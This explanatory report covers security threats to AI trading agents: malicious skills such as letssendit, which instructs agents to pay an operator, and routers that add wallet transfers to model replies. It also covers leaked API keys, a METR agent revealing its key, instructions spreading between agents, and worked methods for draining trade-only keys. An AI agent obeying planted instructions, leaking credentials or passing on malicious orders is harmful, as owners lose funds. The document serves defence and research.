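ClawHub responded to the February reports by screening skills with its own ClawScan and with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills available between February and May. One, published on 17 May, offered help with the charting service TradingView and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as in January.

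Another skill, called letssendit, contained no malware, only instructions for agents to send SOL to the operator's wallet for the joint launch of a new token. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy the token at its lowest price before giving any to the agents. Outside buyers could then mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them. An antivirus program has little to detect in such a skill, because the agent makes each payment with its normal wallet functions. Unit 42 does not say how much SOL the scheme collected. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

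### The LiteLLM package

Owners who avoid unknown publishers can still install malware if an attacker takes over a package they already trust. LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects programs to many language models, and owners can run it as their own model router. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the computers that installed them (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). Either version could have stolen a trading bot's wallet even if the bot's model made no mistake. The published accounts give no total for stolen funds.

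*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to a publishing credential stolen through a compromise of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. According to *AI Supply Chain Attacks* (Crosley, 2026), a group called TeamPCP had on 19 March redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy add-on to code that stole credentials.

### Why encryption does not stop a router

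An agent normally connects to a language model through Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the traffic between two computers. To use a router, the owner replaces the model company's address with the router's. The router decrypts each request and sends it to the model company over a second encrypted connection. Outsiders cannot read the traffic on either connection, but the router has the plaintext of every request and reply.

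Fu and colleagues split a model's reply r into the visible text and the actions, or tool calls, that the agent's software will carry out. In one of the attacks they describe, the router delivers

r̃ = ⟨text, actions ∥ a⁺⟩

where a⁺ is a tool call chosen by the attacker and ∥ means "followed by". For example, a model might correctly decide to sell 2 ether, and the router might add a transfer of the rest to the attacker. The wallet software receives both in the expected format and has no original to compare them with. Making the model better at resisting planted instructions would not help, because the model never produced the transfer.

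A router could also harm a trader less obviously, by lowering the minimum price in a swap so that its operator can sandwich the trade. Even if the router left every message unchanged, its operator could read each order before the wallet signs it and trade first. However, the documented experiments and abuses mainly involve coding agents.

Fu and colleagues tested 400 injected actions on four such agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra safeguards, the agents stopped none of the attacks, whether the router replaced the whole reply, added an action or rewrote the explanation to match. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second language model helped only partly.

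### Tests of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often real routers behave this way. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected an isolated coding agent to each router, carried out every tool call the router returned, and watched for harmful effects.

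Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. Seventeen touched planted login details for Amazon's cloud service, and one took ether from a private key the researchers owned. Crosley, who later checked the full paper, reports that the 17 used the login details, that they and the router that took ether were all free, and that the ether was worth less than $50. Fu and colleagues count 18 routers that abused credentials, presumably by adding the ether theft to the 17.

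Nine is the minimum number of malicious routers, because others may attack only under conditions that the tests never met. Two of the nine had such conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only agents working without human approval on Rust or Go projects. Many Solana programs are written in Rust, so a crypto developer could meet the second router's conditions.

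The sample does not represent all routers, because it came mostly from Chinese-language markets and left out routers that companies run for their own use. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious, but 28 is too few to estimate the rate among paid services precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

A trustworthy router may forward requests to a malicious one, because resellers often buy access from other resellers and the agent's owner sees only the first. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, which other people then used to carry real traffic. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval for each one, so a simple change to a tool call would have been enough to make it run a malicious command.

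A later study found no injected code. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and screened 3,332 replies. But even if the routers were malicious at the earlier rate of 9 in 428, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time:

(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

The requests were also harmless, standalone questions that contained no credentials, so they might not trigger an attack aimed at working agents. The routers had English-language sites and accepted cards or PayPal, unlike much of the earlier sample.

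Wu and colleagues did find other problems in the first round. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. An agent that carried out such a call could trade when its owner had asked only for an analysis. Nine routers gave answers whose accuracy differed from that of the official service. The cause may be a cheaper substitute model, which would probably be easier to mislead, or changed settings or instructions.

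### Pinned versions and signatures

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package. An owner who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious releases automatically. The pin also needs to identify the code itself, usually by a cryptographic hash, because the attackers who compromised Trivy could point an existing version label at different code.

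Pinning also delays security fixes. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make a router send its model-provider keys to an address of their choice. Fixes came out on 9 August 2026, but a router pinned to a version from before March would remain exposed. Pinning does not protect against a package that was malicious from the start, or against a remote service, such as a data provider or MCP server, that changes its answers while its address stays the same. One of the skills Unit 42 found, money-radar, downloaded its financial recommendations each time someone used it, so its publisher could change the advice without changing the skill.

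A signed package lets the installer check that the holder of a particular key approved it. If LiteLLM's developers had kept a signing key apart from their publishing credential, and installers had required a valid signature, the stolen credential alone would not have been enough to get malicious code installed. But a signature doesn't show that code is safe, and the ClawHub attackers could have signed their own skills.

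### Scanners

Hu and colleagues built MalTool to test whether scanners can detect malicious tools. It used language models to write 1,300 small tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials, deleting files and planting false memories. The researchers also hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools. Each malicious tool cost one to four cents to write with commercial models, so an attacker could afford a new one for every upload.

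The table averages the results over the 13 behaviours. The last column gives the share of 1,147 ordinary software projects that each scanner wrongly flagged.

| Scanner | Missed, separate malicious tools | Missed, code hidden in real tools | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
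| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Alarm from any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Using all six scanners together catches most of the malicious tools but also flags two-thirds of the harmless projects. If the same rates applied to Koc's data, where 206 of 67,453 skills are malicious, the scanners would catch about 190 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 44,000 others, too many to review by hand.

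VirusTotal did better on skills from real campaigns. It flagged 150 of Koc's 206, although its results may have influenced which skills were labelled malicious. In MalSkillBench, which includes both real and generated skills, it caught 21.6%. Antivirus programs are best at recognising malware that someone has already reported, which helps against a campaign that uploads hundreds of copies but much less against newly written code. Scanners that look for different things can catch skills that others miss. When Koc compared three scanners, 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one of them. A clean result from any single scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

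### Restricted execution

An owner can run skills and packages in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files they can open and which addresses they can contact. A sandboxed weather skill that can contact only a weather service cannot send an API key to an attacker or read a wallet file stored outside the sandbox. Hu and colleagues warn that these limits are hard to set for each task. The owner is exposed if they are too loose, and useful tools stop working if they are too strict.

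Most of the ClawHub skills asked people to run a command or program themselves, and a sandbox around the agent would not have protected anyone who did so on their main computer. A sandbox also does not stop misuse of powers that the agent needs. A sandboxed trading agent must still be able to request payments, so it could follow letssendit's instructions, act on false prices or carry out a transfer added by a router.

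### Protection against routers

The simplest protection is to connect directly to the model company, although some owners use routers because that company does not serve their country. An owner who needs a router can check its responses. Using synthetic examples, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked commands involving software or websites outside an approved list. According to Crosley, it stopped every ordinary attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew how it worked got past it every time.

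Liu and colleagues propose that model companies sign their replies, so that an agent can detect any change before acting. As of April 2026, they knew of no major company that did so. Signatures would not stop the router from reading private keys and trading plans in the requests.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router whose operator can neither read nor alter the traffic passing through it. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer's hardware that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave and issues a signed statement of that hash, called an attestation. Before sending anything private, the agent's software compares this hash with that of the published, audited program. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, where the program forwards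 each message unchanged to an approved model company. The operator still handles accounts and billing outside the enclave.

AEGIS blocked every type of router attack that Xie and colleagues tested and added about six milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer. The part that handles private messages has only 851 lines of code, so it is realistic to audit. The attestation is useful to an owner only if that code has been audited, because it proves which program is running but not that the program is safe.

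The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, which might reveal when an agent is about to trade, and can refuse to deliver them. The design also assumes that nobody can extract secrets from the enclave by tampering with the hardware or measuring its behaviour. Most importantly for a trading agent, AEGIS assumes that the model and the company providing it are trustworthy. If a planted instruction causes the model to order a payment to a thief, the router will deliver the order intact.

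## Stolen keys and misused interfaces

An attacker with a valid credential can send commands without deceiving a model or compromising its suppliers. Exchanges, wallets and agents' control panels accept commands through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests that other programs can send. API abuse means using a valid interface without permission or beyond what its owner intended. The interface works correctly, so the resulting trades and transfers look like the owner's.

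API abuse can result from three kinds of failure, and each needs a different repair:

- A thief copies a credential and uses it from another computer. The owner has to cancel the credential.
- A program holds its credential legitimately, but the credential permits more than the program's job requires. Binance.US, for example, advises customers to give a tax-reporting service permission to read their accounts but not to trade. The owner has to narrow the permission.
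- An operator leaves a control panel or gateway poorly protected, and a stranger uses the credentials behind it, perhaps without ever seeing them. The operator has to repair the login.

The internet company Cloudflare investigated a case in which attackers had a token that covered a whole account, with no limits on network addresses or the number of requests. Investigators saw about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

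In March 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran agents on a server that was supposed to require a Google login. METR (2026) explained that a flaw had silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the open dashboard, asked the agent for the API key to its language model and used the key for about three weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* gives METR's estimate that the credits used were worth about $600,000. The agent should not have revealed the key, but the attacker could ask for it only because the login check had failed.

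### What each credential lets a thief do

| Credential | What a thief can do | How the owner can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Sign any transaction from the account, including approvals that let a contract take tokens later | Move the assets to a new account before the thief does |
| Exchange API key | Read, trade or withdraw, depending on the key's permissions | Delete the key at the exchange |
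| Session token | Most of what the logged-in user can do on the site | Sign out of every session |

The owner of an ordinary blockchain account cannot cancel its private key, because no company issued it. Some smart contract wallets let the owner replace the key.

An exchange API key usually comes with a secret, a second code that the owner's program uses to sign each request. If Binance generates the key, both Binance and the customer have the secret. Customers can instead generate their own key pair, keep the private key and give Binance only the public key, so a thief who copied Binance's records would not get a usable credential. Neither method protects a customer who gives the secret or private key to a trading service that then leaks it.

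A session token is a code that a website gives a browser after login so the user does not have to type the password for every page. Someone who copies the token can often skip both the password and the two-factor code until the token expires. Many sites limit the damage by asking for a new confirmation before sensitive actions, as Binance does before creating an API key.

### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is an agent that comments on crypto markets. Its developers built it on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating and trading AI agents. At about 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, an intruder reportedly entered the dashboard that controlled AIXBT and queued two prompts ordering a transfer. The agent sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*.

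The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, called this a "dashboard access hack" and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes this denial, but its summary attributes the theft to "malicious prompting" and its text suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent through social-media posts. The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier filed the theft under vulnerabilities of AI systems, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* mentions "malicious prompts".

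The confusion is understandable because the intruder's text did reach the agent as prompts. But the dashboard existed to give the agent commands, so an order in its queue appeared to come from the operators. Even a model that never followed strangers' instructions would have made the payment. In the theft from Grok's wallet, by contrast, the attacker only had to post in public.

The operators of AIXBT needed a stronger login to keep intruders out of the dashboard. They could also have required a second person to approve transfers or kept less money in the wallet. After the theft, they paused the dashboard, moved to new servers and replaced the keys, which makes sense if the problem was access. Classing the theft as prompt injection might instead lead to retraining the model or filtering suspicious posts, neither of which would keep an intruder out of the dashboard.

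The maintainer, 0rxbt, had a reason to reassure holders of the AIXBT token, which fell by more than 21% that day, so the denial is not conclusive. The Block noted that no detailed technical account was available. It is unclear how the intruder got in. A stolen password, a copied session token and a flaw in the login page would each need a different fix.

### How a trade-only key can lose money

Owners often switch off a bot's permission to withdraw, so that a thief with its API key cannot send the money elsewhere. The thief can still take the money by trading against the account.

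Suppose a little-known token is worth $0.10. The thief has 5,000 tokens in one exchange account, and the victim has $10,000 in another. The thief offers the tokens for sale at $1.00 each and uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them. The thief then makes the account sell them back at $0.02 each and repeats both trades.

| Step | Victim's cash | Victim's tokens | Thief's cash | Thief's tokens |
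|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | 0 | $0 | 5,000 |
| Victim buys at $1.00 | $5,000 | 5,000 | $5,000 | 0 |
| Victim sells at $0.02 | $5,100 | 0 | $4,900 | 5,000 |
| Victim buys at $1.00 | $100 | 5,000 | $9,900 | 0 |
| Victim sells at $0.02 | $200 | 0 | $9,800 | 5,000 |

For each round trip, the victim's loss is

loss = Q × (p₁ − p₂) = 5,000 × ($1.00 − $0.02) = $4,900

where Q is the number of tokens, p₁ the price the victim pays and p₂ the price the victim gets back. After two round trips, the thief can withdraw $9,800 from their own account, and nothing has been withdrawn from the victim's. A fee of 0.1% on each side of each trade would cost the two accounts only about $20 in total.

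The thief needs an illiquid token, one with few other buyers and sellers, because in a busy market other people's offers near $0.10 would fill the victim's order before it reached the thief's price.

A thief with a DeFi agent's key could take the agent's funds even if the key only permits swaps. The thief could create a token, put it in a pool with a small amount of stablecoin, and use the key to buy the token with the agent's funds. The payment would go into the pool, and the thief could then withdraw the pool's reserves. A slippage limit would not help if the thief could set it along with the rest of the order.

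### The 3Commas leak

3Commas runs trading bots on its customers' exchange accounts, using API keys that the customers supply. On the night of 19 October 2022, one customer's account at the exchange FTX made more than 5,000 trades and lost nearly all of its $1.6 million. *The FTX wash trading and theft incident* (Wu, 2022) reports that the thief drained the account by trading a small token called DMG. DMG's trading volume rose a thousandfold during the attack, and its price moved by a factor of two or three. Wu also cites an online researcher's estimate that similar attacks took 1,053 ether at Binance US and 301 at Bittrex.

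3Commas and FTX concluded that the keys had probably been obtained through phishing, in which fake websites trick people into entering their credentials. 3Commas denied that its own systems had been breached, according to The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* (2022). FTX promised victims a single payment totalling $6 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX To Reimburse $6M to 3Commas Phishing Attack Victims*.

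In December, 3Commas defended its phishing explanation in its *Update on investigation into API keys and attacks on exchanges*. It said that the attacks had affected fewer than 0.02% of its almost one million keys, that thieves would have used every key if they had stolen its database, and that some victims had never been customers. These arguments were weak, because a thief can take many keys and use only a few, and even if some victims were phished, a leak could have affected others.

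On 28 December, an anonymous person published 100,000 of the keys. 3Commas' chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, confirmed they were genuine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022). By then a group of traders had reported losses of about $22 million. The leaker claimed to have released only a tenth of the stolen keys. If so, the total would be about one million, roughly the number 3Commas had said it held.

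3Commas admitted in its *Notice on API data disclosure incident* that the leak included the secrets needed to use the keys. Whoever published the data had suggested that an employee sold it. 3Commas said it had found no evidence of this, but did not explain in the notice how the data got out.

3Commas asked the exchanges to revoke every connected key. The security specialist Jason Kent told SiliconANGLE that this was harder than resetting its own customers' passwords because the keys belonged to other companies. In November, before the leak became public, 3Commas had started moving keys to a separate storage system called Sign Center.

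Binance tightened its rules a month after the leak. Since 30 January 2023, its system-generated keys can only read an account unless the customer lists the network addresses that may use them. Binance's page on the rule does not mention 3Commas, so only the timing suggests a connection. Cryptohopper, a rival bot service, complains in *Binance API Key Changes* that the exchange gave it six days' notice. Binance had introduced a weaker rule in 2021, under which keys without such a list lost trading permission after 90 days. That rule did not automatically apply to existing keys, according to Binance's *Updates to API Key Permission Rules* (2021).

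3Commas was breached again in October 2023, when intruders got into customers' accounts, mostly ones without two-factor login, and made unauthorised trades. Blockworks' *3Commas hit with second security breach in a year* reports that the API secrets were apparently not exposed this time. Storing keys securely does little to protect customers if an intruder can log in to the service and trade through it.

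### The access token at Virtuals

One exposed credential can give access to others. *PAT-tastrophe* (Liberow, 2025) describes such a security flaw at Virtuals, the platform on which AIXBT was built. A personal access token, which lets a program use someone's GitHub account, was still readable in the history of a public code repository. The token gave access to private repositories containing more keys, including some for the database that held text defining the agents' behaviour.

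An attacker could have used those keys to rewrite what the agents read without sending them a message. This would have been memory injection through a leaked credential, and fixing it would have required revoking the credential as well as correcting the text. Liberow reported the flaw to Virtuals instead of exploiting it. The accounts of the AIXBT theft do not mention this token, so the two cases should be treated separately.

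### A fake trading agent

Thieves can also steal from people who are still looking for a trading agent. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a website that promised an agent able to trade crypto around the clock. The download contained malware called Needle Stealer. HP detected the campaign between April and June 2026 and reported it in September.

The victim opened a genuine Microsoft program, which Windows trusted, but the program loaded a malicious file stored beside it. Needle then looked for any of seven browser wallets, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom. It closed the browser and replaced the wallet with a copy that looked the same. When the victim typed their password, the copy sent it to the attacker, who could then take control of the funds.

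Needle can also steal browser data and login sessions, and imitate the desktop apps for Ledger and Trezor hardware wallets, as Malwarebytes' *Malicious trading website drops malware that hands your browser to attackers* (2026) reported in April. Like many malicious skills on ClawHub, it lured people interested in AI trading. The theft did not depend on any weakness in a language model.

Changing passwords on the infected computer would expose the new ones to the malware. Malwarebytes advises victims to use a clean device to sign out of every session, change their passwords and move their crypto immediately. The crypto must go to a wallet with a new private key, because a thief who has copied the old key can still use it after a password change.

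### How fast thieves find exposed keys

Microsoft reported in November 2026 that an AI agent had searched GitHub, found a leaked application secret and started copying data from the victim's cloud account, all within five minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, and that it succeeded with the correct version about 28 seconds later. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was one observed case, not an average. The five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search, so they do not show how long the secret had been public.

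In a test by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, an agent searched a simulated repository containing nine credentials. It found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including a key that someone had deleted in the next update. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only whether the agent could find them.

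Thieves try stolen keys quickly too. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reported that someone took 53 decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it. An ordinary script can do this, so the speed does not require an AI agent. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* described an undated experiment with exposed Amazon keys, in which the first attempts came within minutes of exposure. Because the two reports measured from different starting points, they do not show that thieves have become faster.

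More attackers appear to be looking for credentials. Attempts to steal them rose from about 1% of the attacks recorded by the security company VulnCheck in January 2026 to between 25% and 35% in September and October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reported that Amazon had found AI agents that stole API keys for language models and used them to pay for further searches. Their targets included self-hosted model routers running LiteLLM. A trading agent's owner who loses such a key may not lose any crypto tokens directly, but could face a large bill, or the agent could run out of quota and stop.

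AI tools also leave more credentials in public. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on GitHub and verified that 2,117 were valid. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found another 2,539 in settings files from the coding agent Claude Code, which had saved whole commands, including passwords, when developers chose not to be asked for permission again.

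Attackers therefore probably find exposed keys sooner now, but none of these studies tested this directly by planting the same decoys in the same places in different years. The studies also mostly concern cloud and AI credentials, not wallet or exchange keys. An owner should still treat a key as stolen as soon as it is published, because replacing it is usually a small loss compared with what a thief could take.

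### Narrow permissions and address restrictions

An agent that only analyses a portfolio needs read permission, and a trading agent rarely needs withdrawal permission. Removing withdrawal permission stops a thief from transferring funds directly, but not from making the losing trades described above. Some exchanges also let the owner restrict a key to certain markets. If a key can trade only bitcoin and ether against major stablecoins, a thief cannot use it to buy an obscure token at ten times its value.

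Keeping each agent's money in a separate account also limits the damage. If an agent's account holds $2,000 and cannot borrow, a stolen key can cost the owner at most $2,000. A smart contract that enforces spending rules can similarly limit losses from a DeFi wallet.

An address restriction makes the exchange refuse requests from any computer the owner has not listed. It would stop someone who found a key on GitHub and tried it from home, but not an intruder who controlled the agent's server.

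Restricting API keys to 3Commas' addresses would have blocked only some of the orders in the 3Commas attacks. In the first phase, the thieves connected stolen keys to new 3Commas accounts and placed orders through the service, so those orders would still have come from a permitted address. The restriction would have blocked the later orders, which came from outside 3Commas. 3Commas closed the gap used in the first phase by refusing to let several of its accounts use the same key.

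### Key rotation

Rotation means regularly replacing a key and cancelling the old one. If the owner rotates a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the stolen key works for another 45 days on average. Rotation on this schedule would rarely stop a thief who uses the key within seconds.

Rotating keys is more useful against old leaks. More than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian found to be valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. One victim of the FTX attacks had not used his 3Commas account for over a year when he lost nearly 104 bitcoin. Binance.US resets a key to read-only if it has no address restriction and nobody has used it for 90 days. This would protect someone who had forgotten about a key, but not someone whose bot trades every day.

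After a known leak, the owner should cancel the key at once instead of waiting for the next rotation. Deleting it from the code is not enough, since Git keeps earlier versions and others may have copied them. Help Net Security also recommends checking for keys or accounts created during the exposure, because an intruder could use these to return after the original key stops working.

Cancelling a trading key can leave the agent unable to manage its open positions. An agent that has borrowed tokens, for example, may be unable to close the loan while prices move against it. The owner needs to set up a separate way to manage those positions before an emergency occurs.

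### Hardware-held keys

A hardware wallet is a device that stores a private key and signs transactions without releasing the key. Malware on the owner's computer cannot copy the key from the device, but a fake wallet app can still prompt the owner to type the seed phrase, from which a thief can derive the key.

The device also cannot check whether a transaction is what its owner intended. In February 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, although the money was in a wallet that required several people's signatures and kept its keys offline. Schneier (2025), in *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*, quotes Bybit's explanation that the attack had "masked the signing interface". The signers' screens hid the effect of the transaction they were approving, which gave the thieves control of the wallet.

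A signing device that needs a person to press a button would prevent an agent from trading autonomously. The usual alternative is a hardware security module, a protected device that signs automatically when an authorised program requests a signature. An intruder on the agent's server could still request signatures, but could not copy the key for later use. Removing the intruder would therefore end the theft, whereas if the key had been copied, the owner would have to move all the assets to a new account.

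### Alerts

Alerts do not prevent the first unauthorised trade, but they can prevent many later ones. If the FTX account lost the $1.6 million evenly over eight hours, it lost about $3,300 per minute. An alert that led the owner to cancel the key after ten minutes would have limited the loss to about $33,000.

An alert that looks only for failed logins would miss a thief with a valid key. Better warning signs are a trade in a token the agent has never held, a sudden rise in the number of orders, or a new key. The owner can also compare the exchange's list of orders with the agent's own log. An order that the agent never sent is strong evidence that someone else is using the key, provided the thief cannot edit the log.

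That comparison would not have exposed a theft like AIXBT's, because the agent carried out an order from its own control panel and its log would match the payment. The operators could instead have set up alerts for every login and queued command, sent to a phone or account that the dashboard does not control. Those alerts would have helped only if someone was awake to read them at 2 a.m.

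## Many agents reacting to the same input

When hundreds of agents run on similar models, follow similar instructions and read the same feeds, one false headline can mislead them all within minutes, and their orders then move the price for everyone else. This is a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error at the same time for the same reason.

Correlation does not change the average number of errors. Suppose each of 400 agents wrongly sells on 5% of false headlines, so that 20 agents sell on average. If their errors are independent, the number stays near 20 and rarely exceeds 33. If the agents are identical, 19 headlines in 20 have no effect and the other one makes all 400 sell. In general, the variance of the number who sell is

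n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of agents, p the chance that each one errs, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors. With 400 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the typical spread more than six times as wide.

Using models from different companies helps less than an owner might expect. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

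### Collusion and infection

In "correlated exits", many agents' stop-losses (orders to sell once the price falls to a set level) trigger together. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, lists these separately from tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate for their own gain without exchanging a message. A colluding agent's actions depend on what the others do, whereas each agent in a correlated exit would have sold even if it were alone. The agents usually lose by selling together.

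Infection needs a compromised agent that passes a malicious instruction to others, which pass it on in turn. Wang and Saxena model the spread with

R = k · p

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p the chance that a reader obeys the instruction and repeats it. An outbreak can continue only if R is above 1. In published tests, hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10.7% of cases. At that rate, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak if ten agents read each message, and 85% if twenty do. These are upper estimates, because the tests did not require the model to pass the instruction on.

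Isolating infected agents can end an outbreak but not a correlated failure, in which no agent is infected. The two can also occur together, if a compromised agent's trades lower the price and healthy agents sell in response.

### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena's FARSIGHT study, separate from their tests of false news, rated 15 academic trading agents on four measures of behaviour in a crash and five of security. No design earned full credit on any crash measure, and 39 of the 60 crash ratings gave no credit. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none described an agent that both recorded where each news item came from and confirmed it with a second source.

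The designs also had much in common. All 15 read past prices, 14 read news, and 12 used models from the GPT-4 family, although some of the released code now supports newer ones.

A low rating shows only that a paper did not describe a control. The individual ratings are also uncertain, because a language model that applied the same criteria disagreed with the researchers on 53% of the judgements. The released code is firmer evidence. Seven designs had an official release, and none of those releases enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the most popular, the only stop-loss was a field the model filled in on its report. QuantAgent's paper described a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its release contained neither.

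The audit also found that two releases ran model-written code on the operator's computer without a sandbox, and four saved memories without checking them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the audit after seeing the researchers' own ratings, which may have influenced it. The researchers also searched the code automatically and settled disagreements between runs by reading the cited lines. Anyone who connects one of these releases to a brokerage account or wallet has to add the missing limits.

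### From model decisions to a market crash

To estimate the damage those missing limits could cause, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade. Each model received each of 108 market snapshots three times, while holding 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. The snapshots differed in the recent price change and in whether the position had already lost 3%. Half included an unsourced headline about a regulator's investigation into the company's accounts.

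| Model | Response to the false headline | Response to price changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sold in 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sold in every case | Usually sold after a large fall if it already had a loss |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sold in every case | Often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it already had a loss |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. They also sold everything when shown a copy of a fake press release that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 2000. Gemini seemed to recognise a hoax from 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House posted from the Associated Press's hacked account. It sold in only 28% of cases when the post named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the researchers replaced the name with "the President". Recognising old hoaxes would not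 protect a model from an attacker, who would write a new one.

The researchers then built a simulated market in one stock with a true value of $100. Each second, the price changed according to

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + λₜ · (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

where λₜ is the price change per share, which grew when the market became volatile. Simulated value traders bought whenever the price was below $100, at a rate of 80 shares per second for every dollar of difference. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents takes. The simulation looked up how often the real model had sold in a similar situation and drew the agent's decision from those odds.

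The false headline lowered the price by 0.1% in a market without agents. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 92% of runs. With 400 agents, it did so in every run, whichever of the three models they used, and the deepest fall averaged about 9.6%. An attacker could profit by selling borrowed shares before posting the headline, without compromising any agent.

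The rate of selling explains much of this fall. The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as others sell, so sales of s shares per second should lower it by about s/80 dollars. A conventional seller who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, which should lower the price by $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. The 400 agents hold the same number of shares, but nearly all of them sell within four minutes, at about 467 shares per second, which should lower the price by $5.83. The rest of the fall probably occurs because whole positions reach the market in bunches while few others are trading.

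Agents can also worsen a crash that wasn't caused by an attack. The researchers simulated a large seller who pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in the US flash crash of May 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell at a loss, the fall deepened to 17.3%. It was 10.8% with Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with Luna agents, so the widely quoted 17.3% applies only to the DeepSeek agents.

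### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The first froze new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally sharp fall, the second stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3%, and the third made agents ignore a headline that no second source had confirmed. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Smaller seller | 2010-sized crash |
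|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze and the loss limit together removed almost all of the agents' effect. Confirmation protected against the false headline but not against falling prices, which were real. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the story, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

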